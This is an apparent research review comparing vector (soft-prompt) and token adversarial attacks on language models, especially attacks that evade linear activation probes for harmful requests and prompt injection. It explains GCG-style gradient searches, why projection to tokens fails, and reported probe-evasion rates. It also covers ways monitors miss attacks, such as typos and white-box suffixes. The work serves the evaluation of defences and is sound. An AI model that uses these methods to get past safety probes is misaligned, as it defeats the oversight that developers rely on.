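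Genewein and colleagues also tested more restricted vectors. In one version, they could choose any two numbers at each position, and the network's embedding layer converted them into a vector of 128 numbers. Because that layer is linear, all the resulting vectors lay on a plane in the 128-dimensional space. These prefixes did not reach the best performance either, so continuous input was not enough by itself. The experimenters, who correspond to the attacker here, also needed access to directions outside that plane.

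Free vectors had limits too. In a second task, the coin landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both biases equally likely, and the network's predictions had to account for both possibilities until the flips showed which was true. Soft prompts of six vectors improved the predictions but did not make them optimal. Using 25 vectors didn't solve the problem either, but changing the network's weights did. Someone who controls only the input is still limited to what the trained network can compute.

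### How much one position controls

Coin-flip networks are too small to show how large the advantage of vectors is in a language model. Fort measured this advantage in language models of various sizes by testing how much of the output an attacker could control. The attacker changed the vectors at the first few positions of a prompt, right after the embedding layer, and tried to make the model continue with a chosen string of random tokens. A model can't guess random tokens, so the information had to come from the attacked positions.

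Fort's theory counts bits. With a vocabulary of V tokens, it takes log₂V bits to specify one output token, or about 15.6 bits if V is 50,000. A vector of d numbers, each stored with p bits, gives the attacker d × p bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input to control one bit of output, then the number of output tokens they can control per attacked position is

κ = dp / (χ log₂V).

Fort calls κ the attack multiplier and χ the attack resistance. The theory predicts that an attacker with twice as many positions can control twice as many tokens, and the experiments confirmed this. The resistance stayed between about 16 and 25 across models of very different sizes. In one demonstration, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers at a single position made a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it output 40 tokens of a poem.

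For a model with 70 million parameters, Fort measured a multiplier of 24.2. The model's activation vectors have 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits in total, so the resistance is 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6), or about 21.7. For each output token they controlled, the attacker needed about 21 numbers, roughly 1/24 of one position's activations.

Fort then ran a token attack on the same model. The attacker chooses only log₂V bits per position in this attack, so the formula reduces to κ = 1/χ. The measured multiplier was 0.12, so the attacker needed about eight tokens to control one output token. Choosing the vector freely at one position gave about 200 times as much control as choosing the token there.

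Most of this advantage comes from the amount of input. The vector contains about 525 times as many bits as the token, but the attacker used them less efficiently, with 21.7 input bits per output bit compared with 8.3 for tokens. In the introduction, Fort describes the two kinds of attack as equally strong per bit to within a factor of 2. The measured ratio is 2.6, which assumes that all 16 bits of every number count. In the published version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (2025), Fort presents the scaling laws as upper bounds and says that models probably don't use the full 16 bits. If they used about six, both attacks would need the same number of input bits per output bit.

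Later work on newer models fit even more text into a single vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector to make a frozen model reproduce a given text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for up to 1,568 tokens from a book, at 99% accuracy. This is partly because the model can already predict many words of ordinary prose. With randomly chosen words, which it can hardly predict, the limit was 792 tokens. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 of them made the smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens.

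These results fit Fort's count reasonably well. A Llama-3.1-8B embedding has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. Kuratov and colleagues found that one such vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by roughly 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. That is 13 or 14 input bits per output bit, slightly below Fort's range, although the two studies measure output differently.

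### Control of the output and use of the model

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy by giving the model the correct text up to each token and checking whether it predicted the next one. A vector can score 99% on this test and still fail completely when the model has to write the text by itself, because an early mistake corrupts everything after it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that the few errors tend to fall on the first or second token. They therefore extended the target one token at a time and continued only while the model reproduced all of it without error. By this stricter test, one vector still held 1,438 tokens on average for Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 380.

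Tarasov and colleagues then tested how such a vector affects the model's other abilities. They placed it in front of questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and left the passage in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge for which the model had to write out its answers, accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the model gave no valid answers. A random vector in the same place did little harm, so the optimisation caused the damage, not just the presence of an unfamiliar vector.

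Neither Fort nor Kuratov and colleagues tested attacks on a probe. They measured only whether the model would repeat a fixed string, whereas an attacker who evades a probe still needs a useful answer from the model. Fort's 200-fold difference therefore doesn't imply a 200-fold difference in the difficulty of evading a probe.

The advantage of vectors over tokens could be smaller against a probe. To dictate a 500-token answer word for word at Fort's rates, an attacker would need about 21 positions of free vectors or more than 4,000 free tokens. But an attacker who wants harmful help usually doesn't know the answer and only has to get the request past the probe, so that the model can supply it. The probe's verdict is a single bit, and at 8.3 input bits per output bit, one free token would be more than enough to control it. This estimate is surely too optimistic for the attacker, because Fort's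 figure comes from random target strings, while developers train probes to give high scores to harmful requests in many wordings, and the input has to keep its meaning. Even so, a token attacker is unlikely to be stopped by a shortage of bits.

Vectors may still be useful for evasion despite the damage that Tarasov and colleagues found. They optimised their vectors only to reproduce text, with no reward for keeping the model's other abilities. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on useful tasks, and these matched full fine-tuning in a large model. Tarasov and colleagues also found that vectors which reproduce the same text equally well can be far apart and nearly at right angles to each other. Because one problem has so many solutions, an attacker might be able to find some that also meet a second condition, such as a low probe score, but this needs to be tested on actual probes.

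### Internal states that no prompt produces

Vectors can also put a model into internal states that no text can produce. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations while the model runs, can produce activations that no prompt exactly reproduces in the unmodified model.

There are only countably many prompts, and each produces one set of activations, so prompts can reach only countably many points in a continuous activation space. Mishra and colleagues show that, under practical assumptions, a steered activation hits one of these points with probability zero. This holds both for random steering vectors and for the usual kind, which researchers compute as the difference between a model's average activations on two groups of prompts. Someone could deliberately choose a steering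 vector that makes the activations match another prompt's at one position, but they would almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations. Their procedure tries tokens at the first position until one produces the given activation, then keeps it and moves to the next position. With ordinary activations, it recovered the original prompts in all three small models they tested. With steered activations, it failed at the first position every time because no token produced a close match. When they instead chose the closest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as if there had been no steering.

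The theorem rules out exact matches but doesn't establish how close a prompt can come. Fractions are also countable, and a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so they can't get arbitrarily close to every vector, but they might get close enough. Mishra and colleagues leave this question for future work. Their proof also doesn't account for rounding in real computers, although a version of a model with 4-bit weights gave similar results in their experiments.

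A text that evades a linear probe could leave the model in a very different state from the one that a successful soft prompt produces. In the two-coordinate example, the vectors (0.5, −0.866) and (2, −1.991) are far apart, but they have almost exactly the same score and both complete the task. The theorem shows that an attacker generally can't copy a steered state exactly with text, but it doesn't rule out text that gets the same verdict from the probe in another way.

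### The supply of token sequences

A token attacker has fewer options than a vector attacker, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows 50,000¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁷⁵, sequences of 16 tokens. If only one in 10⁵⁰ of them got past a probe and kept the request intact, there would be more than 10²⁵ successful sequences. An attacker who tried sequences at random would need around 10⁵⁰ attempts to find one, which would take about 3 × 10³³ years at a billion attempts per second.

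Far fewer sequences of the same length are readable text. Measurements by Tarasov and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many. Their vectors removed about 4,400 bits of uncertainty from an average of 1,438 tokens of book text, or about 3 bits per token. The model then reproduced the text perfectly, so little uncertainty can have remained. At 3 bits per token, there are about 2⁴⁸ typical passages of 16 tokens, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁴. This is probably an underestimate, because the beginning of a text is harder to predict than the middle of a book, and people can write readable but unusual text.

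But an attacker limited to readable text can write a longer prompt. At the same rate, about 83 tokens, or some sixty words, give as many possibilities as 16 unrestricted tokens. Most of these passages have nothing to do with the attacker's request, and the number that do is unknown. Even so, requiring readable text leaves the attacker more than a handful of prompts to try. The difficulty is finding one that works and, in a natural-language attack, keeping it readable during the search.

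Finding a suitable token prompt can be hard even when one exists. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies hard prompts, which are prompts made of real tokens. The problem is to decide, given a model, a set of questions and the desired answers, whether some hard prompt of reasonable length brings the model's error below a chosen level. The paper proves that this is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

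The proof translates a logic puzzle into a specially built model, so that finding the prompt amounts to solving the puzzle. Ordinary language models aren't built to make prompts hard to find, so searching on one may be much easier than the worst case. The theorem also covers only getting particular answers from a model, with no probe involved. A developer therefore can't rely on it to rule out attackers finding a prompt that evades a given probe.

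Earlier researchers showed that, with a suitable model, a soft prompt can make the model memorise any finite set of questions and answers. Yu and colleagues also proved that, for any model, there are some sets that token prompts of limited length cannot make it memorise. This is plausible because a large enough set of questions has more possible combinations of answers than there are prompts, and each combination needs its own prompt. The limit applies when one prompt has to serve many questions. An attacker can write a new prompt for each harmful request, so the limit gives a probe little protection.

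## How the search works with vectors and with tokens

An attacker can use a successful input only after finding it, and searches over vectors and over tokens work quite differently. A harmless task is enough to show how. The searcher has a few free positions at the start of a prompt, followed by the fixed words "We walked along the", and wants the model's next word to be "river". A number called the loss measures progress:

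L = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model assigns to "river". A loss of 1 means a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0 would mean certainty. Both searches use the model's weights, so an outsider can run them only on a model they have downloaded.

### Following the slope

If the searcher can fill the free positions with arbitrary vectors, they can use the gradient of L, a list with one entry for every number in those vectors. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. With 20 free positions in Gemma 4 31B, the gradient has 107,520 entries. The computer calculates them all at once by running the prompt forward through the model and then working backward through the layers. *Claudini* (2026), a study of search algorithms designed by AI agents, uses the common estimate that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass.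 By that estimate, calculating the whole gradient takes as much computation as running the prompt forward three times.

The searcher then moves every vector a small distance downhill:

e ← e − α∇L,

where e stands for the free vectors, ∇L is the gradient and α sets the step size. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, contrast this with token methods, which replace one token at a time.

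A toy model has one free vector (x, y) and the loss (x − 1)² + y². The search starts from a token at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). With α = 0.1, the first step moves the vector to (0.2, 0) and lowers the loss to 0.64. The searcher then recalculates the gradient, which is smaller there, and moves to (0.36, 0). After ten steps the vector is at about (0.89, 0), and the model gives "river" a probability of almost 99%.

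To enforce a limit ε on how far the vector may move from its starting point e₀, researchers measure the displacement d = e − e₀ after each step. If it is longer than ε, they shorten it to length ε without changing its direction:

e ← e₀ + ε·d/‖d‖.

The projected gradient step pulls the vector back into a permitted region, which is unrelated to projection to tokens. With a limit of 0.5, the fourth step in the example would reach x = 0.59, so the searcher pulls the vector back to 0.5. Later steps end at the same place, so the loss stays at 0.25 and the probability of "river" at 78%.

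Real losses are less regular than this one, and a vector search can settle in a local minimum that is not the lowest. But it can always take a smaller step and check the gradient again, which a token search cannot do.

### Swapping one token at a time

A searcher limited to tokens can only replace an embedding with that of another token, however far away that is, and can't move it by a chosen amount such as 0.2. The most reliable way to choose a replacement is to try them all. With 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, that means running about 5.2 million prompts. At a thousand prompts per second, replacing one token this way would take 87 minutes.

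The gradient can shorten the list. If a token has embedding e and a possible replacement has embedding e′, the loss after the swap is roughly

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + ∇L·(e′ − e).

The searcher needs only one gradient and the embedding table to calculate this estimate for every token at every position, without running any of the 5.2 million prompts.

The best-known method of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), the search starts from an arbitrary prompt of fixed length. At each step, the program uses the gradient to list promising replacement tokens for every position. It then randomly selects single-token swaps from these lists, runs each resulting prompt through the model, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

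A search over tokens also has to check that the tokens can be typed. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that GCG converts each candidate to text and back, and normally discards those that come back as different tokens. A search over vectors doesn't need this check because vectors aren't entered as text.

GCG differs only slightly from its predecessors. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), the earlier method HotFlip tried only the replacement with the best gradient score. AutoPrompt, from 2020, tried many replacements but chose the position first, so all its candidates at one step changed the same token. GCG draws candidates from all positions. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the model Vicuna-7B output exact strings, they succeeded with 88% of the strings using GCG and 25% using AutoPrompt. Two older methods that optimise a continuous stand-in for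 the tokens produced no exact matches.

### Why the estimate misleads

GCG has to test its candidates because the gradient gives the slope only at the current token. In the toy model, suppose the searcher can replace the token at (0, 0) with one of three others.

| Token | Embedding | Distance from current token | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.81 | −0.6 | 0.05 |
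| Q | (2, 3) | 3.61 | −3 | 10 |
| R | (3, 0) | 3 | −5 | 4 |

P is the only choice that helps, raising the probability of "river" from 37% to 95%. R lowers it to about 2%, and Q to less than 0.01%. Yet the estimates rank R best and P worst. The estimated losses are also impossible, because −ln p can't be negative.

For this loss, the error of the estimate is exactly the square of the distance moved. A vector step of length 0.2 gives an error of 0.04, while the jump to R gives an error of 9, which is 225 times as large. On the way to R, the loss falls to its minimum at x = 1 and then rises. A vector search would stop when the loss started to rise.

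*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies another weakness. The estimate combines how closely a jump points downhill with how long it is, so a long jump in a poor direction can beat a short one in a good direction. Token Q, for example, lies 56 degrees from the downhill direction and P only 7, but Q gets a better estimate because it is farther away. The paper proposes considering direction first and length second. This would help with Q, but not with R, which lies exactly downhill but too far away.

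*GlitchMiner*, which searches for tokens that models handle incorrectly, instead limits the search to tokens close to the current one, where the estimate is more accurate. In the example, that would lead to P. However, a real token may have few close neighbours, and the best replacement may not be among them.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how good the gradient's estimates are while searching for short texts that strongly activate particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, to learn what those features represent. Among the shortlisted tokens, which had the best estimates, improvements were almost as common near the bottom of the list as near the top, although the largest improvements were concentrated at the top. Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates were more often improvements. So the gradient is useful for narrowing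 down a vocabulary but poor at ranking the tokens that remain.

A search that swaps one token at a time can get stuck even if it tests every candidate. Suppose a prompt contains "New York" and would work better with "Los Angeles". The search has to go through "Los York" or "New Angeles", either of which may be worse than the original. Cardoso and colleagues found that greedy searches from the same starting prompt often gave different results. The typical gap between the best and worst run was 20% of the strongest activation they had seen in ordinary text.

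### What has improved since 2023

Newer methods mostly keep the basic cycle of proposing and testing swaps but make better use of the tests. Cardoso and colleagues start from text to which the model assigns high probability and develop several groups of prompts separately, so that one early success does not displace the others. They also combine swaps based on the gradient with swaps based on the model's predictions. Their method found a stronger activation than GCG did for 70.4% of 486 features.

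A simpler method that used only the model's predictions, without gradients, beat GCG on 43.6% of the features. Gradients gave GCG only a modest advantage, at least on this task.

Cardoso and colleagues also pushed the search toward more natural text by penalizing unlikely sequences of tokens, hoping to steer GCG away from dead ends. Stronger penalties made the results worse across the whole set of features. This suggests that requiring readable text both leaves fewer prompts to choose from and makes a gradient-guided search harder, though a person or a language model writing fluent text from the start doesn't face the same difficulty.

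*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) also improves the search: it reduces the computation needed to build the shortlist by predicting the gradient instead of calculating it. The prediction can be inexact because the search still chooses each swap by its actual loss. The saving is limited when most of the computation goes to testing candidates.

*Claudini* provides the broadest comparison. In one of its benchmarks, a search must find 15 tokens that make a model output ten random tokens. Because the target has no meaning, a method can't benefit from tricks suited to a particular subject. The researchers gave 33 published methods the same amount of computation on five models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. GCG had an average loss of 4.43, and the best published method reached 3.23. Automatically tuning the published methods' settings lowered the best loss to 2.51.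 The researchers also had AI agents write and test new algorithms, the best of which reached 1.85.

These losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, the model typically gave each correct token a probability of about 1% with GCG and 16% with the best new algorithms. That is a large improvement, but still far from reliable control. The improvement was also uneven, and the two algorithms with the best overall average did slightly worse than GCG on Llama-2-7B. The agents had mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, so there may well be room for further progress.

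### Why projection to tokens fails

Because vector search is much easier, one shortcut is to find good vectors first and then project them to the nearest tokens. This works in the toy model, where the vector search ends at (0.89, 0), only 0.14 from token P. But if the vocabulary did not contain P, the nearest token would be the one at (0, 0), where the search began, and projection would undo all the search's progress.

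*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result in real models. The researchers trained a single input vector to change how a model reasons, then replaced it with the nearest token. The loss typically returned to its level before the vector was trained. They concluded that the projection error, the distance between the vector and its replacement, is often too large to preserve the effect.

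Researchers tested this explanation by training two successful vectors separately and evaluating points on the straight line between them. Points near either end still worked, so the vectors could tolerate small shifts. After projection to tokens, none of the points worked, not even the two ends.

They then added random noise during training to make a vector more tolerant. The search still succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate, ten times the spread of the model's own embedding values, but projection failed again. Noise of that size moves a vector a long way. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, its typical length is 0.2 × √4,096, or 12.8. But random noise spreads over all directions, and its typical size along any one of them is only 0.2. Projection can remove exactly the change that the optimisation made, so it can make a vector fail even when it moves the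 vector less than the noise does.

Projecting the vector at regular intervals during training did not help either. The loss jumped at each projection and then recovered, and the jumps did not shrink over time. Zhang and colleagues also tried other distance measures and reduced the number of dimensions before projecting, but neither change helped.

Staying close to real tokens is not enough to solve the problem. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, deliberately trained soft prompts that would project to unrelated text. They used GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. As target texts they chose 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. They started each soft prompt at the embeddings of a target text and trained it to minimise

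task loss + γ × (distance to the target text)²,

where γ determines how strongly the text holds the vectors in place. For comparison, they trained soft prompts of the same length without the distance term. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

On four of the five tasks, the projected text overlapped with the target by at least 94% on average, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2% relative to the unrestricted soft prompt. For film reviews, the overlap was 98.1% and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. On the fifth task, TREC, which involves sorting questions by the type of answer they need, the overlap was 86.1% and the relative loss in accuracy was 2.3%. Very short prompts were harder to control, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

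A soft prompt that classifies film reviews can thus project to an instruction for an unrelated task. The projected text is a poor guide to what the vectors do, and the small differences that projection removes can be important to the prompt's effect. Khashabi and colleagues found that this mismatch was stronger in larger models. At each position they chose the token with the highest dot product, which isn't always the nearest token, but either rule discards the difference between the vector and the token.

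A more promising approach is to prepare for projection during the search. Chacko and colleagues pull the vectors towards the average token embedding as they optimise them, then project once at the end. In tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, they reported that this method succeeded more often than GCG and searched about a hundred times faster. On the random-token benchmark in *Claudini*, however, it had an average loss of 16.48, the second worst of the 33 methods. One likely reason is that far more prompts can get past a refusal than can produce ten exact tokens, so an imprecise result may be good enough in the refusal tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls gradient-based token search "brittle" because it has to convert vectors into tokens.

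### How much longer a token search takes

The compute estimate used in *Claudini* allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of step. One vector step takes as much compute as running three prompts. A greedy step needs the same gradient and also has to test its candidates. With 32 candidates, the number Cardoso and colleagues used for each prompt, it takes as much compute as running 35 prompts, nearly 12 times as much as a vector step. A greedy step also changes only one token, while a vector step adjusts every position. Replacing all the tokens in 20 positions therefore takes at least 20 greedy steps, which use as much compute as about 233 vector steps.

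The main direct measurement is the comparison mentioned earlier. Beyer and colleagues needed about 5 seconds per prompt for an embedding-space search and 1,731 seconds for a collection of six text-based attacks. These were different attacks, not two versions of the same one.

The collection of six attacks ran on one Nvidia H100 processor and tried 727 candidate prompts per request. Of these, 250 came from GCG, 112 from templates that people had written in advance, which require no search, and 25 from a language model that rewrites requests in readable text. Beyer and colleagues also had the model answer every candidate, including intermediate results that some of the attacks would normally discard, which made the collection stronger but slower. The time averages 289 seconds per attack, or 2.4 seconds per candidate, though the attacks surely differ a great deal. The embedding-space search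 processed prompts in batches, which reduces the time for each one.

A fair test would give a vector search and a token search the same model, goal, number of positions and computing time. The figures from Beyer and colleagues are also about refusals, so they don't show how long either search would take against a probe.

### What a failed search proves

A successful token search gives the developer a working prompt that they can check, but failure doesn't show that no such prompt exists, because the search may have missed it.

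In the random-token benchmark, the second explanation is correct. The 15 free positions can hold the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them, so a solution should exist for every target. But on Qwen-2.5-7B, GCG finished with an average loss of 7.62. One of the AI agents in *Claudini*, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, put the target into the starting prompt and reached a loss of 0.04. The researchers excluded this shortcut from their main comparison because they wanted better search algorithms, but the agent's result confirms that much better prompts existed.

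In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested search methods on problems with known solutions. They first used brute force to find prompts that made a model produce a rare string, then ran existing search methods over the same set of possible prompts. Since they knew a solution existed, any failure had to be due to the search. The methods failed in cases where brute force had succeeded, and Carlini and colleagues warned against treating failed attacks as proof that a model is safe. They had much less trouble attacking models through images, and conjectured that better text searches might one day give similar control. Zou and colleagues published GCG the following month.

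A developer can learn more from a failed search if the search usually finds a solution when there is one. Suppose a developer believes there is a 50% chance that some token prompt gets past a probe. If the search finds such prompts 25% of the time, as AutoPrompt did with exact strings, a failure lowers the developer's estimate only to 43%. If it finds them 88% of the time, as GCG did, the estimate falls to 11%. But those rates come from one model and one task, and the developer doesn't know the rate for the probe.

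Tests with known solutions can help estimate how often a search finds a solution when one exists, but they probably make the search look better than it is. Brute force can find only fairly common or very short solutions, and a search may do well on those while missing rarer ones.

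## What direct tests of probes show, and what a fair comparison needs

Few studies have searched for inputs that evade a probe, and fewer still have compared different kinds of input. The main direct comparison is *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* by Bailey and colleagues (2024). Its embedding-space attacks could evade the probes tested, while its token attacks did so only partly, but the two also differed in access and effort. An embedding-space attacker's advantage may therefore come from the vectors, from knowing more about the system, or from searching harder.

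### Probes that look for injected instructions

Most token-only tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email. *Get my drift?* (2024) introduced probes that detect such instructions from the change in activations as the model reads the outside text. In one of its harder tests, the harmless texts contained the same questions as the injected ones, but phrased naturally. Three of five probes on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, still had an AUROC of at least 0.989.

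Rahman and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, found that white-box token attacks evaded such probes on Phi-3 and Llama-3 8B in most cases. This is evidence against treating the restriction to tokens as a strong barrier, but the success rate measures only evasion.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a milder result in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* They studied at which layer a model commits to following an injected instruction, and trained probes to check their answer. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, played a customer service agent for an invented company. A probe on layer 24 of 36 detected every attack at a 5% false positive rate. A white-box token attack, by an attacker who knew all the weights, cut the probe's recall to 48% while the model still followed the injected instructions. A better search might have lowered recall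 further.

The same probe caught every attack that used any of five fixed disguises, such as replacing letters with digits or words with synonyms. The attackers had not adjusted these disguises to the probe, so the contrast with the white-box attack reflects both the kind of input and what the attacker knew.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a matched test in *BASIS*. Their defence uses two probes, one for whether an injected instruction is present and one for whether the model will follow it, and blocks an input only if both fire. An attacker therefore needs to evade only one. Qin and colleagues ran a token search and a search restricted to fluent text against each probe, using Qwen3-8B and 50 inputs per attack.

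| Attack | Model followed the injection | Followed it and was not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, aimed at the "will follow" probe | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Fluent text, aimed at the "will follow" probe | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Tokens, aimed at the "is present" probe | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Fluent text, aimed at the "is present" probe | 49 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Fluent text controlled the model at least as well as unrestricted tokens did in one pair of tests and almost as well in the other, but it never evaded the defence. This is weak evidence that requiring readable text protects a probe, because the two searches used different algorithms and the token search also failed completely in one of its two attempts. Zero successes on 50 inputs is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The tests included no vector attack, and the probes used attention weights, which describe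 how much the last token draws on each earlier one, instead of activations.

Results on injection may not carry over to probes for harmful requests. An injected instruction can be about anything, so an injection probe has to detect that a piece of text is acting as an instruction. A probe for harmful requests can detect the subject and purpose of the request, which the attacker has to preserve to get a useful answer. That could make harmful requests harder to hide, but no test has directly compared the two kinds of probe.

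Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested a probe for harmful requests in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. When the probe fires, their system pushes the model's activations towards refusal. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses a different architecture from most language models, the probe flagged all 100 prompts that a token search had tuned against it. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 15% without the defence, so most of them would have failed with no probe at all. On a transformer, tuning the prompts against the system raised the success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%.

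The adaptive-attack figures in Mitra (2026), *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, should be left out of the count, because Mitra added a note in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. Mitra had tested a probe that reads the first few tokens of the model's reply, and reported that on Llama it caught 65% of inputs chosen from 21 candidates for their low probe scores, and that on Mistral it caught none of the adaptive variants. Mitra also argues on theoretical grounds that a defence which checks whether activations look benign cannot stop an attack whose activations do look benign. This argument does not depend on the code, but it is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open whether an attacker limited to text can produce such activations.

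### Changes that nobody aimed at the probe

Researchers also need to know how a probe responds to changes made for other reasons to tell how much an attack on it achieves. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) provides such a control. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use the active features to interpret what the model represents.

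Li and colleagues changed or added a single token in a short text to disrupt these features. In their main example, on Gemma 2 9B, one token reduced the overlap with the original text's features to between 20% and 30%. To check whether the model's own activations had changed as much, they trained ordinary linear probes for four properties, such as whether a prompt is harmful or a film review is positive. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. Li and colleagues then ran 600 altered texts through each probe.

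Across three models and four properties, the probes' miss rate rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points (range 0 to 4.5). For harmful prompts, it rose by 2.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B and zero on Llama 3 8B. When the researchers read the models' own summaries of the altered texts, they rarely found the inserted token. The token apparently had little effect on either the models' interpretation of the texts or the probes' classifications.

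The attacks didn't target the probes, so these results don't show that linear probes resist token attacks. They show that an attacker can disrupt one method of reading the activations while barely affecting another. So if a token attack raises a probe's miss rate by 50 percentage points, the presence of a strange token alone probably explains very little of the increase.

Ordinary typing errors can do more harm than that. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that about three common typos per message lowered an injection probe's recall by 12 points at a 1% false positive rate. This probe read only one position. Probes that combined many positions lost at most half a point when the typos were close together, and about 3.8 points when they were spread through the message. According to earlier work that *Latent Undertow* cites, typos generally don't change how a model understands the user's intent,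 so a user could accidentally lower the single-position probe's score and still get a normal answer.

A fair comparison should include a control that applies random changes of the same size to both vectors and tokens. The attacker's contribution is the difference in effect between the targeted changes and the random ones.

### What the attackers must have in common

Both attackers need the same goal. If one only has to make the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase, while the other has to get a correct answer to a chemistry question, the first will look stronger whatever kind of input each uses. Both should work from the same list of requests, and the same judge should grade the replies.

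The two attackers also need to be tested against the same probe, with the same weights, layer and rule for combining positions. Wen and colleagues found that a probe on the first layer of Qwen3-4B caught only 13.3% of attacks spelled with digits in place of letters, while the one on layer 24 caught them all. If one attacker were tested against the first-layer probe and the other against the layer-24 probe, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of the layer.

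The number of free positions matters because a vector carries much more information than a token. The natural first test compares twenty free vectors with twenty free tokens. But a customer who types text can usually type more, so the tester should then lengthen the token prompt until it does as well as the vectors or the budget runs out. The result would be a ratio, such as ten tokens per vector for this probe, which is more useful than a yes or no at a single length. The free positions should come in the same place relative to the request in every arm of the test.

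The attackers should have equal computing time rather than an equal number of steps, because a greedy token step takes nearly 12 times as much computation as a vector step by the earlier estimate. The tester should also plot success against computation, not only report the final result, because the vector search may stop improving long before the token search does.

Each search method should also get the same amount of human tuning. Each arm should keep the unmodified prompt as a candidate, because an attacker would leave out a suffix that made the attack worse. For example, Wen and colleagues optimised a token suffix to make the model follow injections, but it lowered the share of injections that worked from 28% to 10%.

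Feedback can greatly change an attacker's success rate even when the available inputs stay the same. Suppose an attacker has 21 wordings of a request, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the probe. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who can see all the scores first and submit the lowest-scoring wording succeeds whenever at least one passes, which happens 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%, of the time. If the vector attacker has the weights and the token attacker sees only whether an input was blocked or passed, comparing their results gives little evidence about the difference between attacking with vectors and attacking with tokens.

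The last condition is whether one input has to work for many requests. Finding a new suffix for each request is easier than finding a single suffix that works for all of them. If one suffix in a thousand worked for any given request, and success on each request were independent, only one in 10³⁰ would work for ten requests. Real requests are related, though, because a linear probe scores them all along the same direction, and a suffix that moves activations against that direction for one request may well do so for others. It is an open question how much harder universal inputs are to find, and the answer could differ between vectors and tokens. The tester should run both versions, comparing universal vectors with universal tokens and single-use vectors with single-use tokens.

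### Misses, useful answers and false alarms

If a vector attack evades the probe 80% of the time and gets a useful answer 50% of the time, the share of attempts that do both could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. In general, if a is the probe's miss rate and b is the rate of task success, the joint rate lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. Finding the exact rate requires counting the individual attempts that do both.

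For example, the attack that did best against Qin and colleagues' defence got 15 of its 50 inputs past the defence, and 45 of the 50 made the model follow the injection. From these totals alone, the number of inputs that did both could be anywhere from 10 to 15. It was 12.

The problem is worse for vectors and tokens than the small gap in this example suggests. Tarasov and colleagues found that optimised vectors can badly damage a model's other abilities, so a vector attack might combine a very high miss rate with useless answers. A token attack might evade the probe less often but do less damage to the model's abilities. The vector attack would then have a much higher miss rate but could have a lower joint rate. The tester should also report how often each attack succeeds with the probe switched off, since otherwise a probe can look good because the model refuses most requests.

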